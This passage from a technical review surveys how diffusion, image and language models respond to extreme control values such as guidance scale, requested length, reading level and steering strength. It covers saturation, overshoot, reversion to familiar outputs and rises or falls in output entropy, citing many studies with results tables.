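| Stable Diffusion | 9 | 49.48 → 44.16 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.25 → 0.37 |
| DeepFashion (people in a given pose) | 4 | 16.36 → 7.73 | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.48 |

Sadat and colleagues describe the drop in precision as small, but a drop of 0.10 or 0.13 means that noticeably more images no longer resemble real ones. The DeepFashion model also lacks variety at low guidance scales, so guidance is only one cause of the problem. They attribute this to the model's small training set of about 10,000 images. They also tried lowering the guidance scale w early in sampling without adding noise, which restored some variety but less than CADS did.

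*Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2025) replaces the unconditional prediction with a second prediction from the same model and caption. The method (ERG) makes this second prediction worse by changing the temperature of the model's attention layers. Guidance then moves away from a poor version of the right image instead of an average over all images. "Entropy" here refers to how widely attention spreads over tokens, so the method doesn't directly raise the entropy of the output.

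The comparison used 40,000 captions, with each method at its best overall settings. Coverage, like recall, measures variety. It is the share of real images that have a generated image close by.

| Method | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 12.81 | 65.7 | 44.0 | 71.1 |
| APG | 11.88 | 66.3 | 45.2 | 73.1 |
| CADS | 11.93 | 66.4 | 45.8 | 73.0 |
| ERG | 13.62 | 70.9 | 41.4 | 73.2 |
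| ERG with APG | 11.37 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues say ERG improves both quality and variety. By itself, ERG improved precision and coverage but lowered recall and worsened FID. Combined with APG, it beat ordinary guidance on all four measures.

CADS raised recall by less than 2 points in this comparison, but by 30 points on ImageNet in its developers' own test. The two tests used different models and data, and they also set the guidance scale w differently. The developers, Sadat and colleagues, fixed w at a high value, while this comparison used the best value for ordinary guidance. A lower guidance scale may preserve much of the variety that CADS recovers.

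### Fourteen properties of a Minecraft building

Guidance can also leave some properties almost unchanged while it exaggerates others. In *Which Structural Constraints Are Learnable?*, Li (2026) trained a generator on 10,310 buildings from the game Minecraft. Like the image models that Zhou and colleagues studied, the generator predicts one token at a time and uses guidance. Users can request categories for six features, such as height or symmetry. Li measured 14 properties of the generated buildings and compared the average of each property with its average in buildings generated without any request.

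A property counted as controllable if some request shifted its average by more than 100%, approachable if the largest shift was 20% to 100%, and unresponsive below that. Nine properties were controllable, including height (266%) and the number of blocks (632%). Four were approachable, such as elongation (64%). Only hollowness, the share of air inside the building's outer box, was unresponsive, at 14%. In another abstract for the study, Li reports counts of seven, five and two, and mentions about 260 block types instead of 513, so the groups may depend on details of the setup.

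A large percentage increase also doesn't prove that the generator did what the user asked. Enclosed space rose by 564%, but it started near zero, so the absolute change was only about 0.006. The score measures how far an average moved, not whether individual buildings met the request.

Ten of the 14 properties had no control of their own and could change only through their links with the requested features. For each one, Li multiplied the strength of the link by how much the property varied in the training buildings. Hollowness, for example, had a moderate link but varied little. The product ranked the ten properties in nearly the same order as their measured shifts (rank correlation 0.88). This fits the GAN result that steering moves a property further when the training data vary more in that property, although ten properties from one generator are weak evidence for a general rule.

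Li also varied the guidance scale in a smaller test, with 24 buildings per request. At a scale of 0, the model still received the request but guidance didn't amplify it.

| Property | Shift at 0 | Shift at 2 | Shift at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 132% | 224% | 240% |
| Number of blocks | 243% | 569% | 603% |
| Symmetry | 149% | 190% | 242% |
| Enclosed space | 158% | 542% | 328% |
| Hollowness | 6% | 12% | 19% |

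Height and the number of blocks rose steeply and then nearly levelled off, like the mean in the Gaussian example. At a scale of 4, symmetry was still rising, while enclosed space had fallen back. Hollowness kept rising slowly, so a stronger setting might have moved it out of the unresponsive group. Li reports that buildings made with the height request used fewer types of block at a scale of 4 than at 2, although their average height was almost the same.

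## What do language models do when asked in words for an extreme?

Most people control a language model by writing the control value into the prompt, as in "write a 10,000-word article" or "make this much more formal". The training range for such a request is rarely known. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick could call 30 words out of range because they had kept longer sentences out of their own data. Users of a commercial chat model can't see its training data, which comes in more than one kind. The model first learns from books and web pages (pretraining), some very long, and then from example instructions with good answers (fine-tuning), most of them short. A request for 20,000 words may be within the range of lengths in the pretraining data but outside the range in the fine-tuning data.

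A tester who sees a model fail at an extreme request can't conclude that the request was outside the training distribution, because the task may be hard or the wording unclear. Success doesn't prove extrapolation either, since the training data may have included similar requests. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes the training data.

### The 2,000-word ceiling

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words. Every model's output levelled off at about 2,000 words. For requests above 10,000 words, the average length fell because the models refused more often.

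Bai and colleagues suspected the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned one pretrained model, GLM-4-9B, three times on the same 180,000 conversations, each time removing answers above a certain length.

| Longest answer kept | Share of the data kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

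The last two training sets differ by only about 2% of the examples, yet the ceiling doubled, so the amount of data can't be the reason. All three models also had the same pretraining, which included much longer texts, so the range that mattered for length was the one in fine-tuning. The ceilings are rough estimates because they come from one model and a few dozen prompts.

Adding 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the fine-tuning data raised the maximum output length above 10,000 words. GPT-4o wrote those answers, although it too stopped at about 2,000 words when asked directly. A program had it plan each article and then write one paragraph at a time, with a target of 200 to 1,000 words per paragraph, so no single request was extreme. This produced texts of up to about 20,000 words, though they were slightly less coherent and sometimes repeated earlier points. Return-conditioned agents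 can outperform the best recording in their training data in much the same way, when the return requested at every step is one that the data contain.

### Requested and delivered length

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking for texts with 100 sections, such as a novel in 100 chapters. The target length came to about 20,000 words, and each model tried five times.

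| Model | Average words | Average sections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45 |

Claude's five attempts had a standard deviation of only 3 words. Its control would seem excellent if tests measured only this spread, which is why He and colleagues warn of "pseudo-stability".

Some outputs stopped early and ended like an ordinary chat reply, with a phrase such as "I hope these sections are helpful", which is a form of reversion. Others contained the first few sections and then skipped to the last one. LongWriter-8B, the model trained on long answers, wrote the most but often repeated itself, and its stories got the lowest quality score (66.7%).

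He and colleagues also tried preventing the model from stopping. Their method blocks the end-of-text token until the last section, bans polite closing phrases and makes the next section title very likely once the current section is long enough. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 15,651 words instead of 445, and its story score stayed at 86.7%. (The abstract reports a 148% gain over "the base model", but that figure matches the comparison with LongWriter-8B.) The small model could evidently write far more than it did when free to stop. But the sections were short, as in the paragraph-by-paragraph method, averaging only about 157 words.

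Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, when *WritingBench* (2025) also found most outputs limited to about 3,000 tokens. Newer models write much more. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), stories averaged 1,241 words for GPT-4o, 8,929 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9,050 for GPT-5. For *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), researchers prompted GPT models for stories of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. They also collected essays, which averaged about 36,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 313,000 for GPT-5. At four characters per token, the GPT-5 essays averaged roughly 78,000 tokens, or two fifths of the target if it was the same as for the stories.

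The newest figures come from *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning in which models write long briefs. With no length limit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words, so the old 2,000-word ceiling no longer holds. Most of the test capped the briefs at 3,000 words, which isn't an extreme request.

| Model | Average words | Shortest and longest | Over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
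| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247 to 3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |

(A content filter cut nine of Fable's briefs short, which probably lowered its average.) These models can write 3,000 words, so the overruns probably weren't caused by an unfamiliar length. A tester who had asked Opus 5 only for 30,000 words might have blamed the wrong length on the size of the request.

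### Counting words without a counter

Unlike the networks of Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick, a chat model receives no running word count and has to estimate its progress from the text.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested how well 26 models do this, with requests from 16 to 8,192 words. If d is the relative error in length, their score for an exact-length request is

100 · exp(5d) for texts that are too short, and 100 · exp(−2d) for texts that are too long

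A text 18% too short scores 40, while one 18% too long scores 70. The best model, o3-mini, averaged 75.4 across all lengths, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. No model consistently exceeded 40 for requests of 4,096 words or more. Because the score drops steeply as the length error grows, these low scores alone don't imply that the texts were drastically short.

When asked for 8,192 words, models refused or otherwise avoided the task, for example by stopping early, in more than 10% of replies on average. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if a model's output limit was lower. Only seven models met the target, even in their longest 10% of outputs.

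Zhang and colleagues then had the models add a word count to their texts. When asked for long texts, the models wrote too little and overestimated how much they had written, and when asked for short ones, they wrote too much and underestimated it. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number, whatever the actual length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) finds the same link between estimating length and controlling it in three small models, whose errors in both grew with the length of the text. But these were absolute errors, so they would grow even if every estimate were off by a constant 10%.

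Reasoning before answering helps in some cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, sometimes wrote a draft, counted the words and revised it before replying. Zhang and colleagues found that this partly corrected the length when the request was for a short text, but still failed when it was for a long one.

Raising a model's reasoning effort can also change the length of its output, even when the length instruction stays the same. In *MA-Bench*, raising the effort setting from low to high under the same 3,000-word cap lengthened Claude Sonnet 5's briefs by 47%, from 1,584 to 2,321 words, but GPT-6 Astra's by only 5%. Both are ordinary settings, so these results don't show what would happen with a reasoning budget far above the usual one.

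Models can also fail to follow requests for very short outputs. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), a Gemini 3.1 model averaged between 2.4 and 2.9 words at every requested length from 5 to 12 words. It hit the target exactly in 21.6% of cases at 5 words and 0.0% at 12. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. Requests for 5 to 12 words are almost certainly within any chat model's training range. The researchers checked for truncation, found no evidence of it and excluded both models from their main comparisons. The setup may still be at fault, because hidden reasoning could use up an output limit without appearing in the saved text.

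### Hard texts that come out harder

Length has an obvious unit, but requests for style often use a scale whose steps the model has to interpret, such as reading levels from 1 to 5. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested such a scale on gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash. The passages missed the requested length by only about 7% to 12% on average, but just 21% to 32% of them had the right difficulty.

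At levels 1 and 2, the passages were about 2 to 3 school grades too easy. At level 3 they were already about 6 grades too hard, and at levels 4 and 5 they were 9 to 12 grades too hard. The property changed by more than the user asked, which is the opposite of saturation. This overshoot began in the middle of the scale, so the extremes enlarged an existing error. The hit rates equal 6 and 4 out of 19, so the samples may have been small, but all three models erred in the same direction.

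### What a model can reach, and whether asking gets there

If a model's output doesn't match the requested value, the model may be unable to produce that value, or it may be able to but not in response to this request. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions from control theory to distinguish these cases.

The set-up is a conversation that begins with an opening. The user then requests a value for some property, and a program measures that property in the reply. The user may give feedback over several turns. The reachable set for an opening contains every value that some series of user inputs can produce from it. The controllable set contains the values reachable from all openings, or in practice from at least 90% of them. Suppose the openings are an empty prompt, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". If a reply of 5 words is reachable from three of the four, it belongs to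 the controllable set at a threshold of 75% but not at 90%.

Calibration is how well the output matches the request. A model could reach every value on the scale and still be badly calibrated, for example if it wrote formally when asked to be casual and casually when asked to be formal. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration by the correlation between requested and measured values and by the average gap between them.

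Their method needs no access to the model's training data or internals. It divides the scale into N bins and samples m conversations from one opening. If a bin has a probability of at least p, all m samples miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most N(1 − p)^m, and to keep it below δ the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With 10 bins and both p and δ at 0.05, that is 104 conversations. A second bound gives the number of openings. The guarantee covers only the requests, openings and scoring program in the test, so a different wording might reach a value that didn't appear in the test.

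In the main text experiment, the user asked for formality between 0 and 1 and told the model the measured score of each reply. None of three small models covered the whole scale within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five scored examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did cover it, and Qwen's typical gap between requested and measured formality was 0.09. Feedback often made the models overshoot. In the few conversations that Cheng and colleagues read closely, Qwen usually worked from the small range of known values in the prompt, taking the example nearest to the request and changing a word or two. A request for 96% formality still produced text that was too formal.

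In another task, models had to write sentences with an average word length of 2 to 10 letters. Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered 61% of the scale, SmolLM3-3B's 18% and Qwen3-4B's 7%. The models mostly failed at the long end, where Qwen tended to produce stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". This is clear reversion under an extreme request, but the cause could be either unfamiliarity or difficulty, since few English sentences average ten letters a word.

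Coverage improved with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But on formality without examples, even the largest model had an average gap of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for text of random formality. The study tested no larger models, so the results don't show how well today's far larger ones would do.

The image results show how far reaching and asking can come apart. When Cheng and colleagues asked for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, followed the number with a correlation above 0.9 and a typical gap of 3.5 objects. When they asked for an object in a corner or in the centre, the models tended to put it in the centre. For colour saturation from 0% to 100%, FLUX-s and SDXL reached every level, but the correlation with the request was below 0.1. Changing the number changed the picture, only not in the requested order. (The main text calls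 saturation "not controllable", while the appendix calls these two models theoretically controllable but uncalibrated.)

### The right amount in the wrong direction

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study what else changes when a user asks for one thing. They measured texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scaled so that ordinary texts run from 0 to 1. They then had models rewrite 64 source texts, each towards 32 goals, with instructions such as "make this much more formal".

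Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 with the same formality. The model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. The steering error is the distance between the goal and the result, √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction as a share of the requested change, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the movement perpendicular to the requested direction as a share of the total distance moved, 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. It equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes.

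Llama-3.3-70B had the best median side-effect score in the Llama family, at 0.718. This corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.452, against 0.770 for random changes. Larger models had lower miscalibration (0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version), but their side effects were hardly smaller.

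Asking a model to change one property of a text can also change a related one. When asked only for harder text, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted both properties to change in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite changes. Each requested value was ordinary on its own, and the difficulty came from combining them. Text can be harder and less formal, but people seldom ask for that.

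More detailed prompts lowered the miscalibration of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.667 to as little as 0.444, but its side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, this small model reached a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. So the model can produce better rewrites but rarely does. Doubling the attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031 each time.

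Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. They limited this test to requests to change either difficulty or formality. The table gives averages.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
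| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| After training against side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by more than half, almost entirely by improving calibration, but it didn't reduce side effects. The untrained model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which helped keep its side effects low, and the trained model no longer did this.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both properties at once. They report that the gap in side effects between matching and opposing changes fell from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap narrowed mainly because side effects increased for matching changes, the easier requests, from 0.216 to 0.322. For opposing changes, they fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

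### Asking for more or less certainty

A user can also ask a model to be more or less certain in its choices, which makes output entropy the controlled property. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* tested this with choices between two options, neither of which was correct. Several open models shifted their entropy in the right direction when told to make their output as certain or as uncertain as possible, and more explicit prompts worked better. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that the models use under these instructions. Adding it as a steering vector changed the entropy without any instruction.

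The control is coarse, however. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked for particular mixtures of answers. When the requested shares changed to 30% A and 70% B, the model's usual answer changed from A to B, but it never produced the requested mixture. In a related test, a model answered survey questions in the role of different people, 50 times for each pairing of person and question. It gave the same answer every time in 57 of 100 pairings, and the average entropy of its answers was only 9% of the maximum.

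The two findings are compatible. A model that moves from a 99/1 split to 90/10 has raised its entropy from 0.08 to 0.47 bits, as instructed, but is still far from a requested 70/30 split, which has 0.88 bits.

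## Does output entropy rise or fall, and why do familiar patterns return?

Output entropy can either rise or fall at OOD control values, for different reasons. One might expect it to rise because training gives the model no examples of what such a value calls for, so the model would become less certain and spread its probabilities over more outputs. But strongly steered language models often repeat a single word, which suggests that entropy can also fall.

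The best evidence for rising entropy comes from classifiers and other predictors, not from generators. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images or text and tested them on inputs unlike the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards the best constant guess, which is the answer that gives the lowest average training loss if it has to be the same for every input.

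For a classifier, the best constant guess is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class 10%, which is an entropy of 3.32 bits. A classifier that gives one class 97% and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so its entropy rises if it moves to the constant guess.

A classifier's probabilities would also even out if unfamiliar inputs simply shrank every output towards zero. To test this simpler explanation, Kang and colleagues trained other networks to predict a number together with its likely spread. The best constant guess for these networks is the average with a wide spread. The predicted spread did grow on unfamiliar inputs, which shrinking outputs can't explain.

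### A weak signal leaves the biases in charge

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds biases, constants that don't depend on the input. Training fits the weights to the directions in which the training inputs vary. In networks trained on digits and small photographs, Kang and colleagues found that more of an unfamiliar input's activation pointed in other directions, to which the weights respond weakly. The signal therefore weakened more from layer to layer. They also calculated that a late layer's biases alone would produce an output close to the best single guess for all inputs.

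Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and 70% of its training pictures show cats. Its score for "cat" is a signal from the picture plus a bias of 0.85. A clear picture of a cat gives a signal of 5, so the total is 5.85 and the probability of "cat" is 99.7%. If the picture is so blurred that the signal falls to zero, only the bias is left, and the probability is 70%.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. A digit classifier moved away from the constant guess on adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause mistakes. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces moved towards the constant guess when the photographs were blurry. When they had speckled noise, it moved away from the constant guess and predicted higher ages. The researchers suspect that the noise looked like wrinkles. In both exceptions the internal signals grew instead of shrinking, which fits the proposed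 mechanism.

An extreme control value may resemble these exceptions more than the rule. Blur removes information from an input, whereas changing a request from 20 words to 40 increases a number without removing any information. The eight datasets include no tests of this kind of numerical change.

### Reversion can also lower entropy

When a model reverts to its common outputs, entropy rises only if those outputs are more varied than the output that the control called for. If a generator's four common outputs have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their entropy is 1.36 bits.

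| What the control called for | Entropy due | Entropy after reversion |
|---|---|---|
| One output at 0.97, three at 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Four outputs at 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 1.36 bits |

Reverting to familiar outputs can raise or lower entropy, depending on how much variety the user requested. If a user asks for maximum variety, entropy falls because the model has returned to its usual outputs.

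Partial reversion can also make entropy rise and then fall within a single sweep. Suppose the control value calls for the second output with probability 0.97, but the model mixes this distribution with its usual one. As the usual distribution gains weight, entropy rises from 0.24 bits to 1.47 when the two have equal weight, and to 1.58 when the usual one has three quarters of the weight. It then falls to 1.36 when reversion is complete. A late fall in entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a new kind of failure has begun.

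The output a model falls back on depends on its training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on questions with known answers. They suspected that on unfamiliar questions the model would revert to the answers it had learned for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning, rather than to the average of all its fine-tuning answers.

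To test this, they used multiple-choice questions with options A to D and changed only the answers to questions the original model found hard. One version spread those answers evenly over the four letters, and another made half of them B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, which has 2 bits of entropy, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C, which has 1 bit.

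The researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions regardless of difficulty, the model's behaviour no longer varied with familiarity, so the effect depended on which questions had the label rather than how many did.

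Training with rewards had a similar effect. The model earned 2 points for a correct choice and lost 3 for a wrong one, so random guessing among four options averaged −1.75 points. It increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. The same unfamiliar question can therefore lead to a nearly random answer or a nearly certain refusal.

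These questions had unfamiliar content rather than an unfamiliar control value, but the idea may also apply to controls. When Bai and colleagues asked chat models for more than 10,000 words, the models refused more often. If fine-tuning had taught them to refuse tasks they couldn't do, a refusal would be a familiar response to an unfamiliar length request, and output entropy could be low.

### Confidence that grows with the input

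Entropy can also fall without any return to common outputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a broad family of classifiers assigns almost all probability to one class as the input grows. These classifiers are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

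Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Take any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number s. After a finite number of bends, the input enters a last region that it never leaves, where every class's score changes in a straight line. If one score grows as 2s and the other as 1.5s, the gap between them is 0.5s, and the softmax turns that gap into probabilities:

| s | Gap between the scores | Probability of the leading class | Entropy (bits) |
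|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.0007 |

The theorem holds for almost every starting input unless two classes have identical weights in the same region, which would be very unusual in a trained network. It does not establish whether the leading class is correct.

The same reasoning applies if only one input keeps growing, as a raw word count would in a ReLU network. Past the last bend in the network's piecewise linear function, the output scores would separate at a constant rate, and nearly all the probability would go to the output whose score had the largest slope. That output might not have been common in training.

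Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. The argument also fails for Transformers, because they rescale their activations internally, and under very strong steering their output entropy settles at a value that depends on the steering vector. Radial basis function networks have the opposite tendency to the one the theorem describes. Each unit responds only to inputs near a stored point, so every unit outputs almost zero far from the data, and all classes get almost equal probabilities.

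The theorem and the results on the constant guess are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues make the whole input larger, so the signal grows with it. In the experiments with rotated digits and noisy photographs, the input's content changed, and the signal shrank as it passed through the network.

### Text that makes itself more predictable

Each word a language model generates becomes part of the context for the next, so a small change in its probabilities can grow as the text continues.

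Repetition is the clearest example. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) describes a self-reinforcement effect, in which a passage becomes more likely to appear again each time the model repeats it. Suppose a model can either repeat its last phrase or choose among eight other continuations, all equally likely. With invented probabilities, the effect might look like this:

| Repeats so far | Probability of another repeat | Entropy (bits) |
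|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

At the start, each of the other continuations has a probability of 0.11, so repeating isn't the most likely choice, but it becomes so after one chance repeat. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the model would then never leave the loop. Under random sampling, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of leaving at each step, even in the last row. Consistent with this, *Penalty Decoding* reports strong self-reinforcement with greedy decoding and much less with random sampling. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), loops continued until the output reached its token limit.

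Familiar phrases are especially likely to get repeated in a loop. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) sorted sentences into five groups by their initial probability. Sentences that started out more probable became more probable still after the same number of repeats. This helps explain why broken output often consists of stock phrases. A steering vector that makes "happiness" more likely may start a loop in the same way, by giving that word a high probability before it first appears.

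Loops may also begin with uncertainty. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) treats repetition and invented facts as fallback behaviours, which a model shows when it is unsure how to continue. In the Pythia family of language models, larger models repeated facts less often and produced more facts, both correct and invented. If this account is right, entropy within a single text could be high where the model becomes unsure and low once it starts looping, and an average over the whole text would hide the change.

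This kind of feedback can also occur in continuous diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine all the words of a text together instead of writing them one after another. These models often feed each prediction back into the next refinement step, which is called self-conditioning. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text. For the smallest version of a model called ELF, the average was 7.28%. The share was above 1.92% in 90% of its texts, but in only 5% of news articles written by people.

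They then multiplied the feedback by a number from 0 to 1, and repetition increased with that number. A separately trained model without the feedback hardly repeated itself. The researchers also found a direction in the feedback that was typical of repetitive texts. Subtracting it at every step lowered average repetition from 7.28% to 4.48%, which supports the claim that the feedback causes the repetition. Since 1 is the model's normal setting, the repetition occurred without an extreme control value.

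### Three regimes of emotion steering

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* shows that models can respond differently to stronger steering. It compares the perplexity of texts from nine models steered with emotion vectors at strengths of 0.005 and 0.05, expressed as fractions of activation size. It sorts the results into three regimes: "surgical" for coherent changes, "repetitive" for repeated words and "explosive" for incoherent text.

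| Model | Regime | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | surgical | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | surgical | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruction-tuned | surgical | 47.5 | 41.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | repetitive | 39.8 | 25.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | repetitive | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | explosive | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | 125 |
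| Llama-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | explosive | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | explosive | 78.8 | 958.8 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | explosive | 40.8 | 958.8 | 24 |

Perplexity fell to 0.3 times its earlier value in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 model because the text became a string of repeated words, such as "contentment contentment". In the Qwen models, perplexity rose sharply as Chinese words appeared in English text.

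The ratio alone can't separate the regimes. It fell furthest in the base Gemma-2 model, to 0.2, yet the study classifies that model as surgical. A final perplexity of 5.0 would usually be a reason to check for repetition. The study attributes the repetitive regime to the small size of the Gemma-3 models, but GPT-2, with about an eighth as many parameters, didn't collapse this way. The evidence that model families differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they differ.

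These numbers are also only indirect evidence about output entropy, because the perplexity comes from a second model. Suppose a steered Qwen model gives a Chinese word a probability of 99%, and the second model gives the same word a very low probability. The steered model's entropy is close to zero, but the measured perplexity is high. Perplexity can also be low when entropy is high, if the steered model spreads its probability over several ordinary words and picks one that the second model rates as likely.

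Greedy decoding makes output entropy harder to infer from the text. The study always took the most likely token, so the text would be the same whether that token had a probability of 30% or 99%. Greedy decoding also encourages loops, so random sampling might have produced less repetition at the same steering strength.

### Few studies record entropy itself

A direct test would record the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each control setting, from ordinary values to extreme ones. Few published sweeps do this. Many studies measure related quantities instead, which are not interchangeable with entropy.

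*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied guidance to the language model Falcon-7b by exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes to the next-token scores. Over about 33,000 prompts, mean entropy was 5.4 without guidance and 4.7 with it. The drop agrees with the narrowing that guidance causes in the Gaussian image example, but the comparison covers only two conditions, so it doesn't show what happens at extreme guidance scales.

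Steering can change output entropy in either direction. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped a model's activations by how surprising the latest token was, then steered towards each group's average and measured the output entropy for each. Steering towards low surprise lowered the entropy, and steering towards high surprise raised it. However, the steering probably stayed close to the training range, because it went only halfway to averages of activations that ordinary text produces.

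Other studies report how predictable the text is to a different model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the unsteered model to measure this. For two of its three steering methods, the text was most predictable near the strength that worked best, so text can become more predictable as steering improves. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) associates ordinary steering with a large "entropy gap" and with repetitive or incoherent text. But repetition and incoherence could accompany opposite changes in entropy, so the gap could be a rise or a fall.

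Some studies calculate entropy from the finished text. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the guidance strength in diffusion language models, including ELF, and measured unigram entropy, which depends only on how often each token occurs. In such a sweep, as a model's text becomes less varied, it also becomes more predictable to a second model (lower perplexity). At the same unigram entropy of 5.40, about that of the web text used for training, the paper's guidance method lowered the perplexity of the largest ELF model's text from 38 to 23.

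Matching the unigram entropy guards against texts that use only a few distinct words, but not against repeated sentences. If a text keeps repeating one sentence of 32 different words, its unigram entropy is 5 bits. But after the first few copies, the next word is almost certain, so the output entropy is close to zero.

Entropy over words can also differ from entropy over decisions. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) studied agents that write some text and then choose an action. The researchers raised the temperature, which makes token choices more random, until a program could no longer find an action in the text. Up to that point, the entropy of the chosen actions hardly changed. An agent can evidently reach the same decision in many different wordings, so anyone who wants varied decisions has to measure the decisions themselves.

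### Which outputs come back?

The essay *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes* suggests that which familiar behaviour returns depends on how the input is unfamiliar. If the model can't extract useful information from the input, it may behave as it does by default. If it can still use the input but the value is extreme, it may behave as it did at the edge of the training range. An unfamiliar combination of ordinary values may produce a mixture of the nearest known behaviours.

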